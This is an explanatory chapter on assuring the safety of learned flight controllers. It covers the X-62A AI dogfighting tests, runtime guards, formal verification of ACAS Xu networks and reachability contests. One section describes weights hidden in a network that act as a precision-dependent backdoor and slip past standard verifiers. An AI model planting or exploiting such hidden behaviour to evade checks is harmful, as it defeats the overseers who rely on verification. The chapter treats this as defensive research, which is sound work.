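The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 belonging to the Air Force Test Pilot School in California. Its computers can make it handle like other aircraft, and since a recent upgrade they can also let an AI agent fly it. (In these programmes "agent" means a learned program that flies an aircraft, not a general-purpose model with a shell and a browser.)

DARPA began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019, using dogfighting, or air combat within sight of the opponent, as the test problem. In August 2020, one of the programme's AI agents beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes how agents from four developers then flew the X-62A. Agents from a separate AFRL programme fought at longer range in the same campaign. According to AFRL, the two programmes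 made 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. All the opponents and weapons were simulated.

Engineers could swap agents in minutes, and the AFRL team could revise an agent with data from a flight and fly the new version within hours. An official in the programme attributed this pace to the aircraft's "safety trip system", which presumably disconnects an agent when the aircraft passes a preset limit. If so, the system let developers retrain agents freely, as Simplex is meant to allow.

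Live dogfights against a crewed F-16 followed in 2023. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The count starts from the first installation of the agents, so it may include some of the December 2022 flights. Kohler does not say how many of the changed lines belonged to the agents and how many to the software around them. The breakdown matters because earlier evidence that a guard works still applies only if the guard itself has not changed.

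The team started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that figure is the closing speed, the aircraft would cover 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the agent independently, but never had to during the dogfights. However, a second is very little time to notice and correct a mistake, so a safety pilot would have had to judge each pass well before its closest point. Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that in May 2024 an agent flew the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, at more than 550 miles an hour in pursuit of a crewed jet.

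It is harder to establish how well the simulator had predicted the agents' behaviour. DARPA's programme manager, Ryan Hefron, said that the December 2022 flights had no major issues but showed "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DefenseScoop's *AI agents take control of modified F-16 fighter jet* noted that DARPA gave no details of these differences, so an outsider cannot tell whether they were slightly wider turns or different tactical choices. Such differences matter for the guard as well as the agent, as the delivery robot's breaches of its limit showed.

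### The flights of 2026

In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that an agent on the X-62A had manoeuvred to evade a missile, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI*. The missile was simulated, according to AIAA's (2026) summary of a press report. Students at the Test Pilot School designed the scenario and shaped the agent's training within hours, using billions of simulated missions. They also tested algorithms that monitor how closely a flight matches its simulation, as Defence Industry Europe reports. If the Air Force publishes the results, they could provide the comparison missing from the public record of 2022.

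In April 2026 an agent flew the X-62A using data from a real sensor tracking a real target for the first time. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). An infrared pod on the X-62A tracked a T-38 jet, and the agent used the pod's data to steer into position behind or near the jet. It flew 27 intercepts across eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Lockheed Martin calls the intercepts successful but does not give the number of attempts or the criteria for success.

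A parallel project tested the guard more directly. In *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, Kohler reports that engineers installed an outside company's agent on the X-62A and tested stronger safety rules meant to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users. An outside agent is a good test case because the guard's operators may know little about how the agent works. Kohler does not report how often the rules intervened or whether an agent ever broke a limit.

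The testing has since spread to other aircraft. In July 2026 DARPA announced that an AI agent had begun controlling another modified F-16 in flight at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida (Military Embedded Systems, *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA*). *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) describes these tests as "human-on-the-loop", meaning a person supervises the agent and can step in.

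### Limits, tactics and targets

The guards in all these flights protected against physical hazards. Auto GCAS guards against hitting terrain. On the X-62A, the trip system and the safety pilot together guarded against dangerous flight conditions, and the agents in the 2022 tests also had to stay inside the boundaries of real airspace. The published accounts mention the safety pilots and the gradual build-up as safeguards for separation from the crewed F-16, but no automatically enforced minimum distance.

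A guard that enforces safety limits doesn't ensure that an agent fights well. An agent may turn the wrong way and give its opponent an easy shot without breaking any limit, and the guard would then let all its commands through. Engineers can specify how close is too close, but they have no comparable formula for a sound tactic. Kohler's account of the 2023 dogfights supports the claim that learned agents can fly close to another fighter without an accident, but it gives no scores and so provides little evidence of their skill.

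The same goes for the choice of target. In the April flights, the testers had sent up the T-38 themselves, so the agent only had to reach it. A guard with perfect data on terrain and airspace would still let an agent intercept an airliner. To prevent that, the guard would need reliable identification of other aircraft, which depends on sensors and perception software that may be as hard to verify as the agent.

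### Agents trained behind a guard

Developers can also switch a guard on during training, which keeps an agent from crashing while it learns. The danger is that the agent may come to depend on the guard, as the pole-balancing networks of Phan and colleagues did. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested this on a much larger scale. They trained 880 agents in simulation, in 88 configurations with 10 random seeds each. (A seed fixes the random choices made in training.)

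The agents learned to balance a pendulum or to dock a spacecraft, in two dimensions or three. Some trained without a guard, and others trained behind one of four kinds. Each guard was either Simplex or a filter, with recoverable states either computed in advance or found by simulation. The team also varied what happened when the guard stepped in during training: the agent could receive no special signal or a small penalty, or the training data could record the guard's command instead of the agent's. Each trained agent then attempted its task 100 times, both with its guard and without.

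The table gives average success rates for docking agents trained behind a Simplex guard using PPO, one of the study's two learning algorithms.

| Task | How the guard found recoverable states | Penalty in training | Success with guard | Success without guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking | Simulation | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Simulation | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | Simulation | No | 50% | 44% |
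| 3D docking | Simulation | Yes | 89% | 92% |
| 2D docking | Computed in advance | No | 85% | 83% |
| 2D docking | Computed in advance | Yes | 88% | 89% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent on runtime assurance. Even within one configuration, the outcome varied with the random seed, so a developer who trains a single agent could get either result by chance. Penalizing interventions made dependence less likely but did not always prevent it.

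Success rates can also hide dependence on the guard. In the fifth row, the agents docked almost as often without the guard as with it, but without it they broke a safety limit on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average attempt. They could speed on the way and still slow down in time to dock. The penalised agents in the last row broke a limit about once in 700 steps. Agents trained with neither a guard nor a penalty broke one on about 132 steps, and those trained with only a penalty did so about once. In this task, then, agents learned caution from the penalty and hardly at all from the guard.

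Recording the guard's command in place of the agent's own worked worst with PPO. PPO agents trained this way never docked in the 2D docking task with a set computed in advance, whether the guard was on or off. On the pendulum, they lasted an average of 65 of 200 steps with the guard off. Agents trained the same way with SAC, the other algorithm, balanced the pendulum well, but SAC agents hardly ever completed the 2D docking task, so the docking evidence is mostly about PPO. Across the whole study, training with a penalty and no guard produced the most consistently good agents.

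Later studies report more favorable results for guards, partly because they address a different question. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) found that agents trained with a filter performed better when the filter stayed on, which is how an operator would normally use them. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a filter need not lower the performance an agent can eventually reach. The proof covers only the long-run performance of the filtered system, so an agent could still behave badly once the filter is removed. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), results on simulated cart-pole and quadrotor tasks were clearly worse when the guard and its penalty were removed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

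For a combat aircraft, the combined performance of the agent and its guard matters most, as long as the guard works. The agent's behaviour without the guard still matters because the guard can fail. The accounts of the X-62A flights omit whether the agents trained with a guard in place and how often the trip system disconnected them.

### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The X-62A's last safeguard was a person in the cockpit, which an uncrewed aircraft does not have. The Air Force is building uncrewed fighters, called collaborative combat aircraft, to fly alongside crewed ones. Kendall has said that progress in Air Combat Evolution contributed to the decision to start that programme. One prototype, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, had flown with mission autonomy software by February 2026 and can take off and land by itself. It is unclear from public accounts whether the aircraft has a separate guard comparable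 to Auto GCAS.

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in California. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. A joint review by the Air Force and General Atomics found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Flights resumed on 21 May after a software correction.

One crash is weak evidence of how often such aircraft fail. This one was caused by a fault in the autopilot's basic flight calculations, the kind of function that a backup controller also needs. A guard that took its weight and balance figures from the same source would have planned its recovery using the wrong figures. Even a guard with correct figures might not have saved this aircraft, because just after take-off an aircraft is low and slow and may be impossible to recover by the time a fault shows.

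## Proving properties of a neural network

Runtime guards deal with a network's bad commands as they arise, but they don't show whether the network will give any. That matters most when the guard itself relies on a network, as the backup planner in the F-16 simulations did. Formal verification tries to prove that a network's output meets some condition for every input in a region, including inputs that nobody has tested.

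### What a proof states

Write N for the network, D for a region of inputs and P for the set of acceptable outputs. The claim to be proved is

for every x in D, N(x) is in P.

For a collision-avoidance network, D might contain every encounter in which another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and approaching fast, and P might contain every piece of advice except "clear of conflict". A single failure, called a counterexample, refutes the claim, but a million tests without a failure would not prove it, because D contains far more than a million inputs.

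A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. It can return "holds", "violated" or "unknown". Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if it returns "holds" only for properties that do hold, and complete if it returns "holds" for all of them. Either quality is easy to get without the other, since a verifier that always returned "unknown" would be sound and one that always returned "holds" would be complete.

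### Two units and an unnecessary failure

Most of the networks in this field are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes

ReLU(z) = max(0, z),

so it passes a positive number through unchanged (the active state) and turns a negative one into zero (the inactive state). In either state the unit is simple linear arithmetic. The trouble is that a verifier dealing with a whole region of inputs often can't tell which state a unit will be in.

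Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and the output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the task is to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The method that needs the least computation tracks the lowest and highest value each quantity can take. Each ReLU receives a number between −1 and 1, so it outputs a number between 0 and 1. This shows only that y is at most 2, so the verifier must return "unknown". The property is true, but the method can't prove it because it ignores that both units depend on the same x and cannot both output 1.

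Splitting the region at x = 0 recovers that fact:

- If x is between 0 and 1, the first unit is active and the second outputs zero, so y = x, which is at most 1.
- If x is between −1 and 0, the second unit is active and the first outputs zero, so y = −x, which is again at most 1.

The two cases cover every input, so y ≤ 1, which is stronger than the task required.

This works well for two units, but with n undecided units there may be 2ⁿ combinations of states to check. For 300 units that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many combinations are usually impossible, and a verifier can skip any unit whose state the bounds already settle, so it may not have to check them all. But the worst case can't be ruled out in general. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete by showing how to turn any puzzle of a standard logical type into a ReLU network. Every known method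 for such problems takes exponential time on the hardest cases.

### Constraint solving and bound propagation

Most verifiers belong to one of two families. Constraint solvers write the network as a set of equations, add the requirement that the output violate the property, and look for a solution. A solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds.

Reluplex works this way. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear equations and inequalities that is unrelated to the Simplex guard. Each ReLU becomes two variables, one for its input and one for its output. The algorithm allows their values to violate the ReLU function temporarily while it repairs violations one at a time. It splits a unit into its two states only after repairing it five times. Each split also tightens the bounds on other units. Katz and colleagues found that after they had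 split about 10% of the units, the bounds often determined the states of all the rest. Marabou is a later tool from several of the same researchers.

Bound propagation carries bounds through the network layer by layer, as in the example above, but the better tools use straight lines instead of single numbers. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. In the example this gives

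y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The x terms cancel, and the property follows without any splitting. This works less well for deep networks, because the gaps between the ReLUs and their lines add up over the layers until the final bound is too loose to prove anything.

The verifier α,β-CROWN then splits the problem and bounds each part again, which is called branch and bound. It tunes its α values, the slopes of the lower bounding lines, to make the final bound as tight as possible. Its β values incorporate the splits into the bounds. Almost all of this runs in parallel on graphics processors (GPUs), which explains much of its speed.

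With unlimited time, a constraint solver always produces either a proof or a counterexample. Bound propagation alone can return only "holds" or "unknown", but adding branching makes it complete. In practice, both families run out of time on hard problems. Many tools first search quickly for counterexamples, since finding one makes a proof attempt pointless.

### ACAS Xu: a lookup table turned into 45 networks

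The field's standard test case is based on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It is a version of ACAS X, a planned successor to the system on large airliners. ACAS Xu gives one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak (1.5° a second) or strong (3° a second) turn to the left or right. The designers computed the best advice for a grid of encounters in advance and stored the results in a table of more than 2 GB. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), the table was too large for existing avionics.

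Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The researchers picked nine values for the time, combined them with the five possible previous advisories, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the remaining five quantities as inputs and has six layers of 50 ReLUs. It outputs a score for each advisory, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The 45 networks together need less than 3 MB.

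The networks were apparently never fielded. Katz and colleagues described them as an early prototype. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes a controller from the standards group RTCA that takes its advice from lookup tables, and presents the networks as a proposed alternative. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) still proposed another way to shrink the tables, and called the networks the most widely used reference implementation in the literature. The networks are important as a research benchmark, and they suit this role because their inputs are a handful of physical quantities, so an engineer can write down what the output should be, which is much harder for images.

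### The Reluplex experiment

Engineers had previously tested the collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, which respond to a continuous range of inputs and could behave incorrectly between the tested points.

They first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on two of the networks, using eight deliberately simple properties and a four-hour limit. The best of the five, Gurobi, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, and the slowest took 93 seconds. They then checked ten more realistic properties.

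| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved on 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Same encounter: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved on 1, violated on 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | Proved on all | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear" | 42 | Proved on all | 3.5 hours |
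| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
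| 10. Intruder far away, in a different network: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

Reluplex settled 166 of 171 cases in about ten days of computing, proving the property in 130 and finding a counterexample in 36. This is far better than one would expect for networks of 300 units, which have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of active and inactive states.

The violations had different causes. On property 8, Reluplex found an input for which the network disagreed with the original table. Signs of the discrepancy had already appeared in simulations, and the team planned to correct it by retraining. The 35 violations of property 2 were acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, so after an earlier turn they may rate "clear" worst even when the intruder is far away. The fault there was in the property, so the check had in effect provided some validation of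 the specification as well as verification of the networks.

The proofs are also narrower than their short descriptions suggest. Property 3 covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost exactly ahead, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet a second or more. At those speeds they would close that distance in less than a second. The proof rules out the obviously wrong advice "clear of conflict" at that moment, but it doesn't rule out a collision, which depends on how the advised aircraft moves as it follows successive advice.

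The team also tested whether small changes to an input could change the advice. For two of five chosen points, Reluplex found a nearby input that changed the advice. For another point, it proved that the advice was stable. The proof took six seconds when each input could vary by up to 0.01 and four hours when each could vary by up to 0.1, presumably because more units were undecided in the larger region.

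### What verifiers can do in 2026

VNN-COMP, an annual contest for neural network verifiers, shows how much the tools have advanced. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost, and whoever proposes a set of problems chooses the time limit for each one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers eight teams and 16 regular sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 24 regular sets with 3,373 problems.

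The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. But almost a third of the problems concern tiny sentence classifiers, and without these the share falls to 91%. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, including the five that Reluplex had failed to solve. One of these tools, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45. Faster hardware accounts for part of this improvement, but probably not most of it.

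The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on a selection of the problem sets. A network's parameters are chiefly its weights.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Reworded sentences keep their label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advice in given encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Estimate is stable, moves in the right direction and stays in range | 62 of 62 |
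| Power-grid planners | 4,000–680,000 | Planned settings break physical limits by no more than a tolerance | 68 of 69 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny pixel changes don't alter the label | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9–1.8 million | Pixel changes don't alter the label | 36 of 45 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Pixel changes don't alter the label | 18 of 18 |

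All 36 solutions for the traffic-sign networks were counterexamples, and no tool proved any property of these networks. Yet two of the three networks identify more than 95% of German test signs correctly. High accuracy on ordinary photographs is evidently a poor indicator of whether a small, deliberately chosen change can fool a network.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN handled the largest network easily, partly because some of its problems allow changes to only one pixel. The vision transformers were much harder, though they are about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, contain more complicated operations than ReLUs. The designers of this problem set had already made their transformers easier to verify by cutting them to two or three layers and replacing one of the usual operations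 with a simpler one.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. I would not put much weight on this result, because the designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so a false claim of proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the contest.

Language models are far larger than any of these networks. Leading American companies mostly don't publish their models' sizes, but Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released openly in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer. The developers of NeuralSAT, which placed fourth in the contest, have begun work on verifying large GPT models, but a complete proof about a model that runs an AI agent is a long way off.

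Even a fast enough verifier would need a property to prove, and the sentence classifiers show why stating one is hard. One of them is meant to detect when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which the small classifier then labels. To build each verification problem, the designers took a sentence, generated reworded versions and drew the smallest box around the resulting lists. The verifier checks whether the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. It found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but a point in a box may not correspond to any real sentence, and a rewording that the designers didn't think of may fall outside it. The proofs also leave out the language model that produced the numbers. For an agent with a shell, somebody would have to describe every situation in which a command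 deletes a customer's records, in terms of the text that the model reads and writes.

### Rounded numbers

A proof usually assumes that the network computes with real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after every step. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because the computer cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. In double precision, the answer is 1. The order of operations also matters, since subtracting first would give 1 in both.

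Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can make a proof false. They tested image classifiers trained to resist small changes, using a complete verifier called MIPVerify. They darkened an image to the point where the verifier only just certified that no permitted change could alter its label, locating that point to within a brightness step of about one part in ten million. Then they took the permitted change that came closest to altering the label and added tiny random noise until the real program mislabeled the image. They found such images for several standard ways of running the same network, each with its own pattern of rounding errors.

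This problem seems manageable for an honestly trained network, because the attack works only where the property holds by a very small margin. A developer could require a margin larger than the worst possible rounding error. Jia and Rinard are right that an arbitrary margin guarantees nothing, so the developer would have to calculate that error, which takes work but is possible in principle.

The problem is worse if the supplier of the network is dishonest. Szász and colleagues hid a small group of weights in a digit-reading network. These weights perform a sum like the one above and change the network's answers depending on the result. The network read 98.11% of test digits correctly in one precision and 0.11% in the other. They ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers, including β-CROWN, a direct ancestor of this year's winner. Every configuration missed a backdoor that operated only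 in a precision different from the verifier's own. Verification in exact arithmetic would not help, because the proof would not cover the rounded arithmetic that computers use to run the network.

Other backdoors depended on the order in which numbers were added. With one, the network failed on a GPU when it processed images singly but worked normally when it processed ten at a time. All ten configurations caught that backdoor but missed a subtler version. The subtler version didn't activate in any of the eight environments the team tried, so it is weaker evidence of a practical danger than the precision backdoor. A military buyer that accepts networks from outside companies should probably take the precision backdoor seriously.

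### How the verifiers' developers have responded

The developers have known about rounding from the start. Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt their equations when it exceeded one millionth, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness when the tool runs on an ordinary processor, but not when it runs on a GPU. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, who include developers of several leading tools, look for solutions in the design of programming languages. Szász and colleagues credit them with independently identifying the same "implementation gap" between a network on paper and the network in use.

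The contest organisers tightened their rules in 2026. A counterexample must now lie exactly inside the permitted region, and the organisers run it through one fixed version of the software to check that the output breaks the property. If the output falls short of breaking it by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't count the result against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases may still come out differently on another computer.

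Anyone can check a counterexample by running it, but a claimed proof is harder to check. Ordinary bugs may be a bigger threat to proofs than rounding. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955 such answers, largely because of a last-minute bug. NeuralSAT gave 94 and α,β-CROWN gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although an AI coding tool, Claude Code, wrote it in two months under the direction of researchers at Stony Brook University. The true counts may be higher, because a false proof is usually detected only when another tool finds a counterexample. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check.

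Checkable proofs would catch bugs in the verifier, but not a difference between the proved network and the deployed one. Szász and colleagues offer no solution to this second problem, but expect that one will require strong assumptions about the computer that runs the network. If the computer always performs the same operations in the same order, bound propagation can follow that order with the same precision and rounding, and its bounds then hold for the deployed network. Jia and Rinard suggest networks that use whole numbers, which avoid floating-point rounding. Either approach could suit a flight computer that runs one small, frozen network. Both would be harder to apply to a language model in a data centre, where the provider processes many customers' requests together in batches of varying size.

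## Proving safety for the whole control loop

Verifying a neural network does not prove that the aircraft using it is safe. Each ACAS Xu proof covers one piece of advice at one moment, but a collision depends on how the aircraft moves as the advice changes. To rule out a collision, engineers have to analyse the networks and the motion of both aircraft together throughout the encounter, usually with reachability analysis.

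### From one set of states to the next

The analysis starts from a set of states, such as every height and speed the aircraft might have when the network takes over. It then repeats three steps:

1. Bound the network's output over all the states in the set, using a verifier like those in the previous section.
2. Push the set through the equations of motion, allowing every command within those bounds.
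3. Enclose the result in a simple shape, such as a box, which becomes the set for the next step.

Write g(x) = f(x, π(x)) for one turn of the closed loop. In the notation of a tutorial, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), each new set must satisfy

X̂ₜ₊₁ ⊇ g(X̂ₜ).

The new set therefore includes every state the system can reach, and possibly some it never reaches. If no set up to 20 seconds includes an unsafe state, the system is safe for 20 seconds. If a set does include one, the system may never actually reach that state, so the result is "unknown". Tools use these approximate sets because computing exact ones is generally intractable for a neural network and nonlinear motion.

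The surplus can grow quickly. Suppose the network in the aircraft that must stay within 30 metres of its assigned height removes half of any height error e each second, so that the next error is e + u, where u = −e/2. If the first error is at most 10 m either way, the true error is at most 5 m after one second, 2.5 m after two and 1.25 m after three. A crude verifier uses only the ranges of e (−10 to 10) and u (−5 to 5) and adds the worst cases, so its bound grows to 15 m, 22.5 m and 33.75 m over the same three seconds. By the third second it can no longer prove the 30-metre limit, even though the controller stays well within it, because it does not account for the correction always opposing the error.

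Better tools keep that fact by writing the command as a function of the state. They still have to simplify their sets sometimes, which also adds states the system can't reach. For example, if a square set of states rotates by 45° at each step, the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the square, and the next step rotates the whole box. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) measured it on a simulated rover with three state variables, and the gap between a set-based tool and a tighter method widened as the time horizon grew.

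The tighter method works on a fixed grid of states, so errors from enclosing shapes do not compound. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 cells per variable, the rover's three variables required a million cells, and an aircraft with 12 would require 10²⁴. Set-based tools have the same problem when they split the starting set into smaller boxes to reduce the surplus. Ten pieces per variable make 100 boxes for two variables and a trillion for 12. Simplifying the sets also introduces an error that grows dramatically in high-dimensional systems, according to *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026).

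### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the 45 ACAS Xu networks prevent collisions under favorable conditions. The other aircraft, the intruder, flies straight at constant speed. The protected aircraft also keeps a constant speed, has perfect sensors, and follows each piece of advice immediately and exactly. A real system would have to cope with much more, but these assumptions rule out sensor noise and slow pilots as causes, so any collision must result from the advice or the system's limits.

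A collision here means that the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. Encounters begin more than 60,760 feet apart (10 nautical miles), just outside the system's range. A forward analysis would have to start from an enormous set of encounters, so Bak and Tran started from the collisions:

1. They divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 small sets, according to position, heading, both speeds, the latest advice and whether the aircraft were also closing vertically.
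2. For each set, they computed where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. For a fixed rate of turn the equations of motion are linear, so this step is exact.
3. They ran the networks on those earlier states and discarded the ones in which the networks would have given different advice.
4. They repeated the second and third steps on the remaining states. If none remained, that collision could not happen. If the aircraft got back to more than 60,760 feet apart, the search had found a complete path from an ordinary encounter to a collision.

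The third step works only if the network has to be run on a finite number of states. Bak and Tran therefore rounded the state before it entered the network, at first to 500 feet, 100 feet a second and 1.5 degrees. All states that round to the same values get the same advice, so one run of the network covers them all. The method doesn't require bounds on what happens inside the network, so the network's size and type hardly matter. But a proof covers only the system with rounding. When the search found a collision, they replayed it on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft missed each other, they made the rounding finer and searched again.

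The search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also happened with the original networks. In one, a fast intruder approached an aircraft that was too slow to get clear, even though the networks advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range. A second was worse, because the protected aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. In a third, the intruder flew at only 390 feet a second. A few seconds before the collision, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180° to 180°. Both angles mean directly behind the aircraft, but they are far apart as inputs to a network. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause.

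They did prove the rounded system safe, under the same assumptions, for a narrower operating domain in which the protected aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. They could not prove the system safe between 950 and 1,000 feet a second, where the search found a real collision at 964.

For comparison, the researchers ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. When the two aircraft stayed at the same height, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, there was only about one collision in every 14 batches, and the protected aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet a second in any of those collisions. Anyone relying on these simulations might have concluded that only slow aircraft were at risk.

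Reluplex's proofs about the same networks are still true. The networks advise a turn when an intruder is close and straight ahead, but their advice also turns an aircraft into a collision it would otherwise have avoided. Evidently none of the proved properties excluded that turn. The input-output proofs showed that the advice was sensible in selected situations. Such proofs are useful for finding defects, but they provide very little evidence about whether aircraft that follow the advice will collide.

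The study is strong evidence against the networks, but not against the lookup tables they imitated. The method also takes much less computing time than an earlier analysis, which needed 227 processor-hours for a simpler system with both speeds fixed. Bak and Tran handled larger networks at the same speeds in 61 seconds, or about two processor-hours at most. But rounding is practical only for networks with a few inputs, since even a grey image of ten by ten pixels has about 10²⁴¹ possible values.

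### The reach of current tools

The annual ARCH-COMP contest compares tools for proving properties of whole control loops. In 2026 four tools attempted 12 tasks with neural controllers, according to the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026). The systems had at most 12 state variables, and the networks had at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. The table gives a selection.

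| Task | State variables | Network | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance | 6 | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 5 s | Proved by all four tools, each within 4 s |
| Quadrotor reaches and holds a height | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s | Proved by two tools, in 33 s and 58 min |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | Proved by two tools, in 2 and 7 min |
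| Same robot, trained for robustness | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | Proved by all four tools, in 2 to 33 s |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advice | 9 networks, 5 layers of 20 | 10 s | 3 of 8 cases proved, 5 violated |
| Spacecraft docks within a speed limit | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s | Unsolved |

Several tasks had more than one version, making 23 problems in all. Together, the tools proved 14 and found violations in seven. One of the remaining two was the docking task. Simulated dockings looked stable, but the reachable set computed by one tool, CORA, "explodes over time". Another tool, JuliaReach, completed a proof after halving the range of starting speeds. The other problem was to balance a pole on a cart, with a new command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 turns of the loop in ten seconds. CORA solved it only after shrinking the starting range of each variable to 40% of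 its original size, which left under 3% of the original set.

Both unsolved systems have four state variables, a third as many as the quadrotor, so the number of variables is not the only obstacle. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the docking failure to the curved shape of the speed limit and the trouble with the pole to the frequent control steps. The longest period for which any tool proved a task as set was 20 seconds. The results hardly differed from those of 2025, apart from some gains in speed, although the organisers also reused the same 12 tasks. Training networks to be robust may be an easier way forward than building better tools, because CORA needed 412 seconds for the robot's ordinary network and about two for the one trained to be robust.

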